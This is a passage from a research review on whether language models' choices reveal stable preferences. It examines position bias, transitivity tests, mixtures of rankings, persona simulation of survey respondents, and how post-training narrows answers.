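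A stable average preference does not necessarily reflect a value. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked models to choose between pairs of numbers, baby names and fictional cities, where no answer is better than another. For each kind of item, they showed each model 200 pairs in both orders, using 50 paraphrases of "Which of these two names do you prefer?" Across all the paraphrases, models chose the larger number 70 to 79 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever name came first 82 per cent of the time. Small changes of wording strengthened or weakened some of these leanings, often for no obvious reason. These data could produce an orderly ranking of numbers, but few people would conclude that the models care about large numbers.

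### Are survey questions closer calls?

Political survey writers look for questions that divide the public, whereas many of the outcomes on Mazeika and colleagues' list are easy to rank. If models learn from text on both sides of political disputes, their scores for opposing policies would probably be close together. Survey items would then resemble the narrow list in the table, and models would reverse their answers more often even if wording had the same effect on every question.

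Differences in subject may partly explain why some tests find coherent preferences and others do not. In the ladder experiment, when models answered without reasoning, an average of 68 per cent of curves were monotonic on ladders about life and species, compared with 40 per cent on religion and 38 per cent on personal freedom. Moore and colleagues likewise found models less consistent on controversial topics. But only one of the 100 ladders was about religion, and three were about personal freedom.

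Noise could produce this unevenness, because errors of equal size reverse more answers where the model values the options more equally. Ajayi and colleagues argue that the unevenness rules out noise, on the grounds that noise would spread evenly over subjects. They also suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text, which is compatible with the models valuing the options more equally on those subjects.

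The choice of items also affected the ladder results in another way. The test's designers left out outcomes that vary only in quantity, including 17 sums of money from $1 to $100 million, which would probably have made the easiest ladders. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that every model it covers satisfied monotonicity, meaning that it preferred more of a good to less. The paper also reports that, even on simple questions, a model could be coherent about economic content and still respond to irrelevant features of the menu.

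The choice of test items is unlikely to explain the whole conflict. Mazeika and colleagues chose many pairs that looked nearly tied, which should have made clear preferences less common, yet GPT-4o still clearly favoured one outcome in most pairs. They also elicited utilities for 150 American policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, but used these to compare models with politicians. Refitting those utilities under several wordings and counting how many proposals changed rank would show directly whether choices between political outcomes are closer to ties.

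### Does coherence still rise with scale?

Wang and colleagues found a trend similar to the one Mazeika and colleagues reported, but it was weaker once they removed models with strong position biases. In *Mind the Gap*, the match between models' stated values and their choices in dilemmas rose with capability in only one of three versions of the test, the one that allowed neutral answers about values but not in the dilemmas. The correlation across 16 models was 0.58 in that version, and slightly negative and not significant in the other two.

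The ladder experiment contradicts the claim that coherence rises steadily with scale, but less sharply than its main result suggests. When GPT-5.4 Nano, Mini and the full model compared two steps side by side, accuracy rose with size at every stage, with or without reasoning. This measure is the closest to the one Mazeika and colleagues used, a direct choice between two outcomes of clearly different value. The gain disappeared only when the researchers tested whether choices against 30 other statements preserved the whole order.

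The experiment can't show why Mini did better than the full model. Ajayi and colleagues wonder whether distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, makes the smaller model more coherent. Six of their 16 configurations belong to the GPT-5.4 family, so a peculiarity of that family would strongly affect the comparison.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original one, which is that more capable models are better at ordering clearly different outcomes, partly because they are less prone to choose by position. Small models can already come close to the maximum on easy questions, and among models that are already capable, larger ones do not reliably make more coherent choices. Reasoning made a bigger difference than size within the GPT-5.4 family, where Nano with reasoning had more monotonic curves than the full model without it. None of these results shows that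 larger models have firmer preferences on close calls, where most prompt-sensitive answers seem to occur.

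## Is the variation random error around a single ranking?

Mazeika and colleagues fitted one set of utilities to each model and attributed every remaining inconsistency to random error. A good fit can't show that the inconsistencies were random, because the method would also treat those caused by a second ranking, or by a habit of picking "A", as random error. But random error leaves a recognisable pattern in the choices, which researchers can test for.

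### The pattern that random error leaves

Suppose a model has a fixed score for every option and adds an independent error to each score, always of the same typical size. The chance that A beats B then depends only on the gap between their scores, and it grows with the gap. If A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. This gives a condition that statisticians call strong stochastic transitivity:

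$$\text{if } p_{AB}\ge\tfrac12 \text{ and } p_{BC}\ge\tfrac12,\quad\text{then } p_{AC}\ge\max(p_{AB},\,p_{BC})$$

Here *p* is how often the option named first wins. If errors are normally distributed, and A beats B 84 per cent of the time and B beats C 69 per cent of the time, then A should beat C 93 per cent of the time. The argument works for any distribution of errors. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) uses the same reasoning to rank chatbots, where the win rate can be any increasing function of the gap in merit.

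A model that switches between two rankings can break the condition, even if it follows each ranking perfectly:

| Share of draws | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 40% | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Overall | | A wins 60% | B wins 100% | A wins 60% |

Since B always beats C, a single ranking with random error would require A to beat C every time, but A does so only 60% of the time. With three rankings in equal shares (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B), the choices even form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785 for elections, where each ranking belongs to a different voter.

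### Seven models fail the test

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young tested seven open models with 7 to 35 billion weights on four tasks. Two tasks called for judgment about which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The other two were factual questions about which of two American cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, which makes 1,225 pairs per task.

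The researchers asked about every pair in both orders and in four wordings, labelling the options with random letters. They measured how far the win rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, averaged over all triples of items. They also simulated 1,000 sets of choices from a single ranking with independent error. The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task.

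Combining answers from different prompts could have caused the shortfall, so they repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. For every reported pairing of model and task, the shortfall was larger than chance would produce, though by widely varying amounts. The typical excess over chance was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was 0.02 points, which is statistically significant but too small to matter.

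The option labels are harder to rule out. According to the published procedure, each pair of items was randomly assigned two letters and kept them throughout. If a model is biased toward the letter K over Q, that bias affects a pair labelled with those letters the same way every time, while pairs with other letters are affected differently. A model with a single ranking could then fail the test. Chawla and colleagues did not repeat the test with the same letters for every pair.

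### A single ranking can also fail

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with independent, identically distributed error could produce these choices. This doesn't rule out a single ranking with errors that differ in distribution or depend on one another.

The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used already allows for unequal errors, because it gives each outcome its own variance. If outcomes A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 7.5, A beats B 84 per cent of the time but beats C only 76 per cent of the time, because C's utility varies much more. The ranking by mean utility never changes, yet the choices violate strong stochastic transitivity, which here requires A to beat C at least as often as it beats B.

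Linked errors are especially likely in the car dilemmas, where two options may be the same person crossing on a green or a red light. Suppose a model slightly favours hitting the person who crosses on red. It may do so 95 per cent of the time when both options are old women, since nothing else differs. When it compares either woman with an athlete, it also has to weigh age against fitness, and may judge this differently each time. It could then choose to hit the woman crossing on green over the athlete 55 per cent of the time, and the woman crossing on red over the athlete 60 per cent of the time, where the condition would require 95 per cent. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate linked errors from multiple rankings.

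A fairer test of the noise reading uses a weaker condition: if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least half the time. GPT-OSS 20B violated even this condition in one published example. It usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Neither unequal variances nor the linked errors described above would produce that cycle. However, this is only one triple, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

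### How many rankings does a model need?

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model that allows up to five rankings. For each choice, it draws ranking *k* with probability *π*. It then either tosses a coin, with probability *α*, or chooses according to the scores *θ* in that ranking:

$$p_{ij}=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+\frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

They summarise the result as an effective number of rankings, which gives less weight to rankings with smaller shares. Two rankings with shares of 60 and 40 per cent count as 1.96 rankings, and two with shares of 90 and 10 per cent count as 1.38.

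| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

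\* The fitting procedure did not settle properly, so the estimate is unreliable.

To check that the mixture's extra rankings did more than add flexibility, they hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted the hidden choices at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest on the car dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and city populations.

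The factual tasks make it hard to interpret the extra rankings as competing values. On average, models needed 2.4 rankings for the two judgment tasks and 2.3 for the two factual ones. Cities have only one true order of population, yet DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion", but attribute the extra rankings in moral judgments to multiple values absorbed in training. The fitted numbers look the same in both cases, so the three rankings a model needs for the car dilemmas may also reflect confusion.

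A single ranking is enough to describe some models' answers to moral questions. In the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B had one ranking, which protected children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals. This resembled the most common ranking among the people who had judged the same dilemmas. But Gemma 4 failed strong stochastic transitivity on this task. All eight model-task pairs whose effective number of rankings was 1.00 failed the test. A mixture of rankings can't explain those failures, but linked errors or the letter labels might.

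Wording could also account for some of the extra rankings. The transitivity test was repeated separately for each wording and order, but the mixture was fitted to all the answers together. Two of the four wordings gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian judging jokes. If a model ranks jokes one way as a comedian and another way without a role, the mixture would include two rankings, though the model might have only one for each prompt.

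### Moral choices, one prompt at a time

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Do large language models rank moral values?* by testing each order of the options separately. They gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, short descriptions of two situations and asked which was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or physical care. One pair consisted of a boy throwing rocks at cows and a former general saying he would never buy an American product.

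They took the descriptions from an existing collection, sorted them into six sets, from more to less severe, and presented each set in two orders, giving 60 sets of choices across the five models. Instead of sampling, they read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly, so no inconsistency could come from chance draws. They checked each set against three conditions:

| Condition | Sets that met it, out of 60 |
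|---|---|
| One ranking predicts the more likely answer for every pair | 36 |
| One ranking predicts it, with a probability of at least 90% for every pair | 8 |
| Some mixture of rankings reproduces all the probabilities | 13 |

The 36 sets of choices are good evidence of some order. If a model favoured one side of each pair at random, its 21 choices would fit a ranking only 0.24 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting one ranking, six of them decisively.

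Under the mixture condition, if A beats B in 70 per cent of draws and B beats C in 80 per cent, A must beat C in at least 50 per cent, because at least that many draws rank A above B and B above C. Any mixture of rankings must satisfy limits like this, but 47 of the 60 sets did not. This counts against the idea that models draw from several consistent rankings, at least for these models and questions. The test is strict, though, because it allows almost no margin for small departures, whereas Chawla and colleagues asked only which model predicted better.

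Reversing the order of the descriptions changed the ranking, or whether there was a ranking at all, in 26 of 30 cases. Some of these changes only swapped two neighbouring principles, but others were large. In one set, Grok ranked harm to physical wellbeing as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other. No sampling was involved, so these changes were systematic effects of position.

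When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. All four placed physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. The researchers call this an artefact, which seems right for averages across different descriptions but less so for averages across the two orders, a standard way to remove position bias. Averaging only the two orders within each set of descriptions would have shown how much of the disorder came from position. The shared ranking may also reflect the descriptions, since people had rated violations of physical care as more severe than violations of loyalty in all six sets of descriptions.

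An earlier study by some of the same researchers found far fewer violations. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) had ten Llama models choose between gambles, such as a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 or an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75. They tested 300 combinations of model, gamble set and format. Ten of them showed substantial evidence against a mixture of rankings, and one showed substantial evidence against the weaker single-ranking condition. All the violations came from chat models, and the base models had none.

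This doesn't show that the base models had preferences. Song and colleagues combined the answers from both orders, so a model that always picked the first gamble would score 50 per cent on every pair, which satisfies both conditions. A model that followed one ranking half the time and its exact reverse the other half would also score 50 per cent on every pair, so win rates can't distinguish it from a model with no ranking.

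### Fixed scores, shifting prompts

There is one sense in which the noise reading is always true. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster prove that picking a token by the usual temperature rule is equivalent to a random utility model. Each token *i* has a score *s*, to which one adds a random error *ε* scaled by the temperature *T*, and the highest total wins:

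$$U_i=s_i+T\varepsilon_i$$

The errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution, which gives exactly the probabilities of the temperature rule. So when someone repeats an identical prompt, the variation in a one-token answer is random error around fixed scores.

This would be true of any scores, even those of a model that writes nonsense, so it isn't evidence of a preference. The scores also belong to the tokens "A" and "B" in a particular prompt, not to the options those tokens stand for. If the variation is random error around a single ranking, each option must keep roughly the same score relative to its rivals when the prompt changes.

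Buchanan and Foster tested this with 12 models choosing between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its risk. The choices were orderly when averaged over both orders of presentation, but position affected some individual answers. In the seven open models, position alone decided none of the 1,260 choices in which one portfolio was better in both respects, 14 per cent of those that traded return against risk, and 42 per cent of those designed to be nearly tied. This fits the noise reading, which predicts more errors in close calls, except that the error is always in the same direction.

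Adding an inferior option also changed the models' choices. Under the temperature rule, a third portfolio shouldn't change the odds between the first two as long as their scores stay the same. When the researchers added one that was worse than both, the odds between the original two typically rose or fell by a factor of about 15 for Gemma 4 31B. The factor was only 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, but this model hardly distinguished between portfolios in the first place. One extra percentage point of return raised a portfolio's score about forty times as much in Gemma as in Llama.

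The wording of the question could change the preference itself. The researchers estimated each open model's aversion to risk, *β*, for their original wording, a compact list and a version with synonyms, such as "select" for "choose". They assumed that a model values a portfolio at *μ* − *β*(*μ*² + *σ*²), where *μ* is the expected return and *σ* the standard deviation, both in per cent.

| Model | Original | Compact list | Synonyms |
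|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

Suppose one portfolio returns 6 per cent with a standard deviation of 15, and another returns 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 35. On these estimates, a model prefers the safer one if its *β* is above 0.0054. Gemma 4 would lean towards the riskier portfolio under all three wordings. Ministral and Llama 3.1 8B would lean towards the safer one under the original wording and the riskier one when given a list. Each estimate is based on hundreds of choices, with position effects removed, so random draws can't explain the difference.

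Reasoning didn't remove the effect of position either. Dividing the researchers' estimate of position bias by the effect of return shows how much extra return an option's position was worth. For Llama 3.1 8B, coming first was worth about 4.5 percentage points of return when the model answered at once and 14 points when it reasoned first. The effect also grew in the other three models tested, and in Qwen 3 8B it switched to favouring the second option.

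### What this says about a standing desire

If the noise reading had passed every test, each model would have one ranking in its weights that explained its choices across conversations. A standing desire requires something lasting like this, though a lasting ranking isn't enough. One ranking explains Gemma 4 31B's answers about city populations, but that doesn't show that it wants New York to be bigger than Denver. Its single ranking for the car dilemmas may likewise be a stable judgment about what people would find acceptable.

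Models could still have standing desires even though the simple noise reading fails. It fails in large part because the errors are often systematic, unequal or linked. The capable models still rank clearly different options consistently, and a standing desire could explain this. The evidence for such desires is much weaker when the options are close, and it is weak even on average for a model such as Llama 3.1 8B, whose attitude to risk depends on the layout of the question.

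If a model draws from several rankings, only the set of rankings and how often it draws each one stay constant. One could describe the model as having several standing desires that compete, or as having only a disposition to form a different occurrent desire each time. Chawla and colleagues avoid this question by claiming only that models behave as if they had several rankings. Their data couldn't show which description is right, because they asked one question per conversation. If a model adopts a whole ranking at the start of a conversation, its answers to several comparisons within that conversation should be more consistent with each other than answers from separate conversations. To test this, researchers would have to keep the model from seeing its earlier answers, since it might otherwise try to be consistent with them. They could, for example, start several continuations from the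 same opening text.

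## Are the answers samples from a learned population of human views?

The mixture models in the previous section assume that a language model draws on several rankings. If it does, the rankings may come from the training text, whose millions of authors disagree about taxes, abortion and much else. According to the sampling account, a model that has learned to predict what these people write answers a question about values as one of them would, and which person that is can change between conversations. Two of its answers may then conflict for the same reason that two people's answers to an opinion poll do.

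### From predicting text to sampling views

In pretraining, the network incurs a penalty for each token equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose 60 per cent of writers continue "The rich should pay" with "more", and 40 per cent with "less". A network that gives "more" a probability of 0.6 and "less" 0.4 incurs an average penalty of 0.67. One that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 incurs 1.85, because the penalty is large whenever "less" comes next. The average penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match the writers' proportions, so a well-trained base model should reproduce their disagreement.

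Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write this as a mixture:

$$p(u\mid c)=\int p(u\mid c,z)\,p(z\mid c)\,dz$$

Here *c* is the text so far, *u* is what comes next, and *z* is the author's unstated beliefs, goals and mood. The term *p*(*z* | *c*) is how likely each kind of author is, given *c*, and *p*(*u* | *c*, *z*) is how likely that kind of author is to continue *c* with *u*.

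Suppose a question about taxes could come from two kinds of author, and the model treats them as equally likely. Ninety per cent of the first kind want higher taxes on the rich, and 30 per cent of the second kind do. The model will favour higher taxes 60 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3). If the prompt mentions running a small business, and this raises the second kind's share to 80 per cent, the figure falls to 42 per cent. At temperature zero the answer reverses, although neither kind of author has changed its views. Rewording a question could have a similar effect, since different people tend to use different words. Swapping the order of two options gives almost no evidence about who the author is, so the sampling account doesn't explain why that also reverses answers.

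In 2022, writers on AI safety began to call language models simulators. A physics program can use the same equations to simulate a hawk hunting and a stone rolling downhill, without having any goals itself. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied the idea to chat assistants, which they compare to performers in improvised theatre. In their example, a game of 20 questions, the assistant "thinks of" an object and a person tries to guess it. If the person gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the assistant will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it never chose one. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the assistant likewise never commits to one character, and that the underlying simulator has no preferences of its own, "not even simulated versions".

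The game is weaker evidence about values than about objects. It shows that a model need not settle on an answer before writing it, but someone who hasn't yet picked an object for a game can still have a firm view on taxes. A model with a firm view would give the same answer each time its reply was regenerated. Shanahan and colleagues also focus on base models, but most models in this report have had post-training.

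### Simulated survey respondents

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, tested whether a base model could stand in for particular groups of people. They wrote short first-person descriptions of thousands of participants in the American National Election Studies, covering details such as race, age, party and church attendance. They then measured how likely GPT-3 was, given each description, to complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for" with each candidate's name. The candidate with the higher probability matched the person's reported vote 85 per cent of the time for the 2012 election, 87 per cent for 2016 and 89 per cent for 2020.

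The descriptions included the person's party, which makes most votes easy to predict. Agreement was 97 per cent for strong partisans but between 53 and 62 per cent for independents who leaned towards neither party. The measure also used only the candidate the model rated likelier. If 70 per cent of people with a certain description voted for Trump, a true sampler would name him 70 per cent of the time, and this measure can't test whether the model does.

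Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared whole distributions of answers. They put 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls to nine models, recorded the probability of each option, and compared the results with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Their score for a question with *N* options in order is

$$1-\frac{W}{N-1}$$

where *W* is how far along the scale the model's answers would have to move, on average, to match the people's. A score of 1 is a perfect match. All 60 groups were closer to the American public as a whole than any of the models was. Base models came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models that had been through post-training came closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. One of these, text-davinci-003, typically gave a single option a probability above 0.99, and it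 approved of Joe Biden more than 99 per cent of the time. It had turned the most common liberal answer into almost the only one. Telling models to answer as a member of a group helped only modestly.

A score of this type can be high for a model that answers at random. Suppose 20, 35, 30 and 15 per cent of people choose the four options on a scale. A model that gives every option equal probability scores 0.93, and one that always gives the most popular answer scores 0.73. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) found that this matters in practice when they put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models. Smaller models strongly favoured whichever answer had the label "A". Averaged over different orders of the answers, base models of every size gave the options nearly equal probability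 on every question, including one that asks whether the person has given birth in the past 12 months. Most people answer no, so a model that sampled from the population should nearly always do the same.

Post-training moved models' answers away from an even spread across the options, but only the largest models moved consistently towards the census responses. GPT-4's answers resembled people's most, though they were closer to the census than to an even spread on only six of the 25 questions. The groups that the base models in Santurkar and colleagues' study seemed to represent best were also those whose answers were most evenly spread.

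Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got similar results with other styles of prompt, including one based on Argyle and colleagues' work, so style probably doesn't explain why GPT-3 did so much better at predicting votes. A more likely reason is that Argyle and colleagues' prompts described the speaker. In terms of the mixture, GPT-3 seems to have learned a good deal about what a given kind of author would say, *p*(*u* | *c*, *z*). When a bare multiple-choice question didn't specify the author, base models did not answer as a typical American would.

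More recent results are mixed too. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that simulated samples from GPT-5.4 still differ meaningfully from human ones. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that, on the European Social Survey, adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from about zero (−0.03) to a moderate 0.52.

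### Does each conversation produce one coherent person?

A poll covers many people, but each person's values are related to one another. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranges 19 basic values in a circle. Neighbours, such as independence and novelty, tend to occur together in one person, while opposites, such as independence and conformity, tend not to. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow this pattern within a conversation.

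They gave six models a 57-item questionnaire on these values, with all the items in one prompt, and repeated it 300 times for each of five kinds of prompt. One kind gave no persona. The others told the model to answer as a person with a certain value (such as "obeying all rules and laws"), certain demographic details or a certain name, or as a character that a model had written. For each set of 300, the researchers mapped the values so that those that rose and fell together lay close to each other. They compared this map with one based on 53,472 people. The table shows the total squared distance between the two maps at a temperature of 0.7, where 0 is a perfect match.

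| Model | No persona | A value | Demographic details | A written character | A name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

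Naming one value in the prompt gave the closest or nearly the closest match for every model. The models rated that value highest, its neighbours on the circle slightly lower, and the opposite values lowest, so they rated the 18 unnamed values much as a person would.

The experiment supports only half of the sampling account. The models' answers reflected which values go together, perhaps partly because Schwartz's theory is well known, but the answers varied because the researchers named a different value in different runs. A model that sampled people on its own should produce the human pattern without a persona. The six models tested, all post-trained, did worst or close to worst in that condition.

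In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) tested whether models playing a character keep the same values after chats about different topics. They told 21 models to play characters such as Gandalf, simulated a short chat about a topic such as chess, grammar or jokes, and then gave a 40-item version of Schwartz's values questionnaire. If Gandalf cares more about helping others than another character does after a chat about chess, he should also do so after a chat about grammar. For the best model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, the correlation between the characters' rankings after different chats was only 0.43, or 0.50 when it played real people. Humans were more consistent even over years, with correlations of 0.57 for children followed from age 10 to 12 and 0.66 for adults followed from 20 to 28.

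As chats got longer, the characters drifted towards one shared profile. The correlation for Mixtral fell from 0.42 after three messages to 0.15 after 43, while the order of values within each character stayed fairly steady. When the researchers gave Mixtral no character to play, its order of values was much steadier, with a correlation of 0.84 between topics. Kovač and colleagues calculated this figure separately for each arrangement of the answer options, so a tendency to pick answers in a certain position could have raised it. Still, every model with post-training was steadier on this measure than its base version.

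### How post-training narrows the answers

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation for this steady default. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. In the mixture, *p*(*z* | *c*) then puts most of its weight on one character in most contexts. Kang and colleagues make a similar argument, and found that post-training moved models away from human conversation. Base models predicted real people's replies about as well as their own. After post-training, the same models predicted their own replies very well and people's much less well, even when instructed to write as the user.

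Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured the narrowing directly. They asked GPT-4o to answer Pew questions as people with particular demographic details, and repeated each combination of person and question 50 times at temperature 1. In 57 per cent of cases, all 50 answers were the same. Because each simulated person's answers varied so little, the combined answers of 100 simulated people matched the public poorly. Their distance from the real poll results averaged 0.46, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o to estimate how the public would answer, the distance fell to 0.22, so the model described the spread of opinion more accurately than it reproduced it.

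To find out where the narrowing happens, Jang and colleagues asked models to pick options at random with given probabilities, such as A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. In OLMo 2, whose developers released a copy of the model from each stage of training, the average distance from the requested probabilities rose at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training on example responses, 0.41 after training on preferred responses, and 0.44 after training on problems with checkable answers. Extra training doesn't always have this effect. A version of Qwen 2.5 with a large amount of further pretraining, mainly on code, sampled as accurately as its base model (0.17 against 0.20), whereas the chat version scored 0.54. The base models were also far from perfect samplers, and the comparisons between base and chat versions cover only small models, with seven or eight billion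 weights.

Raising the temperature is not a practical remedy. On some of the tasks, GPT-4o's first choice scored more than 14 points above its second. At temperature 1, a gap that large gives the second choice about a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled. Recovering a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

Changing the prompt brought back some of the lost variety. For each simulated person, Jang and colleagues put the options in a random order, used one of three phrasings, and put the description in one of three places. The distance from the poll results fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Almost any extra variety would have reduced that distance, but the gaps between simulated Democrats and Republicans also came closer to the real ones, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68. Some of the variation that looks like noise when researchers reword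 a question may therefore be left over from the range of views the model learned in pretraining.

The default character isn't fixed either. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in models' activations that corresponds to the Assistant persona, and describes models' position along it as "somewhat fragile". Deliberate prompting and the natural course of some conversations can both move a model away from the Assistant.

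### Representing a want and having one

An archive of interviews can contain thousands of opinions about taxes without having any preference of its own. If the sampling account is right about base models, their weights are in some ways like the archive. They hold information about what many kinds of people want and about which words suggest which kind of person. A base model that favours higher taxes in 60 per cent of conversations and lower taxes in the rest has a lasting disposition to express both views. Santurkar and colleagues state that they don't regard models as having opinions of their own, only as reflecting those of the people involved in making them.

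Post-training weakens this argument. If a model gives the same answer about taxes in nearly every new conversation, the answer no longer reflects the spread of views among authors, and something in the weights favours one side. That is closer to what we would expect from a standing desire. Learning the answer from people doesn't count against this, since people also learn most of their political views from others.

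However, GPT-4o also gave narrow answers when the question didn't call for a view. When Jang and colleagues asked it for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 per cent of replies. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52 per cent.

A model that describes the spread of public opinion accurately but doesn't reproduce it in its own answers may have a view of its own, or may be poor at sampling. A committed socialist can estimate that 40 per cent of the public opposes a wealth tax and still support one every time. GPT-4o's behaviour on the Pew questions looks like this, but it also described a 70–30 choice between A and B correctly and then always picked A.

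Several kinds of evidence could distinguish a model that samples from human views from one that has its own view and one that answers out of habit, with no view behind it. If a model is sampling, its answers should be nearly unanimous on questions where people agree and divided where people disagree. A model that is almost certain about everything is not sampling, and neither is one that is equally likely to say yes or no when asked whether someone has just given birth, though most people would say no.

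Another test is whether a model's answers to related questions fit together. If a model always favours higher taxes on the rich, one can ask about inheritance tax and a tax on yachts, or have it choose between two budgets. As with competing rankings, the answers of a model that samples from human views should fit together better within one conversation than across several, while those of a model with one settled view should fit together equally well in both cases. A model answering out of habit, with no view behind its answers, should answer each question consistently, but its answers to different questions should not fit together at all.

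Rozen and colleagues' results without a persona look more like the empty habit. The models' answers hardly varied between runs but were inconsistent across items that measured the same value. GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first, while people rank it 16th, and ranked caring for those close to you 18th, while people rank it first. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and a newer model might answer more consistently across items. The same questionnaire could test this if researchers compared the items within each value as well as the averages.

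## When does variation show a preference that depends on context?

Suppose a woman chooses a suit over a tracksuit at the office, and the tracksuit over the suit at home. Her choices conflict if we ignore where she was, but we wouldn't conclude that she picks clothes at random. On the context-relative reading, a model's answers change with the prompt for the same kind of reason. But one could explain away any pair of conflicting answers like this.

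In an example from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice chooses Rome over mountaineering, staying at home over Rome, and mountaineering over staying at home. These choices form a cycle, but Maurice says that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would be cowardly, so it is a different option from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. His defence sounds reasonable, but anyone could remove a cycle from their preferences by redescribing the options. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* discusses Broome's objection that the requirement of transitivity would then rule nothing out.

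A language model's inconsistent answers are even easier to explain away as context-dependent preferences. Röttger and colleagues put 62 propositions to GPT-3.5 in ten wordings. One could credit the model with 620 preferences, one for each proposition in each wording, and none of its answers would contradict them. But those preferences would not help us predict how it would answer an eleventh wording.

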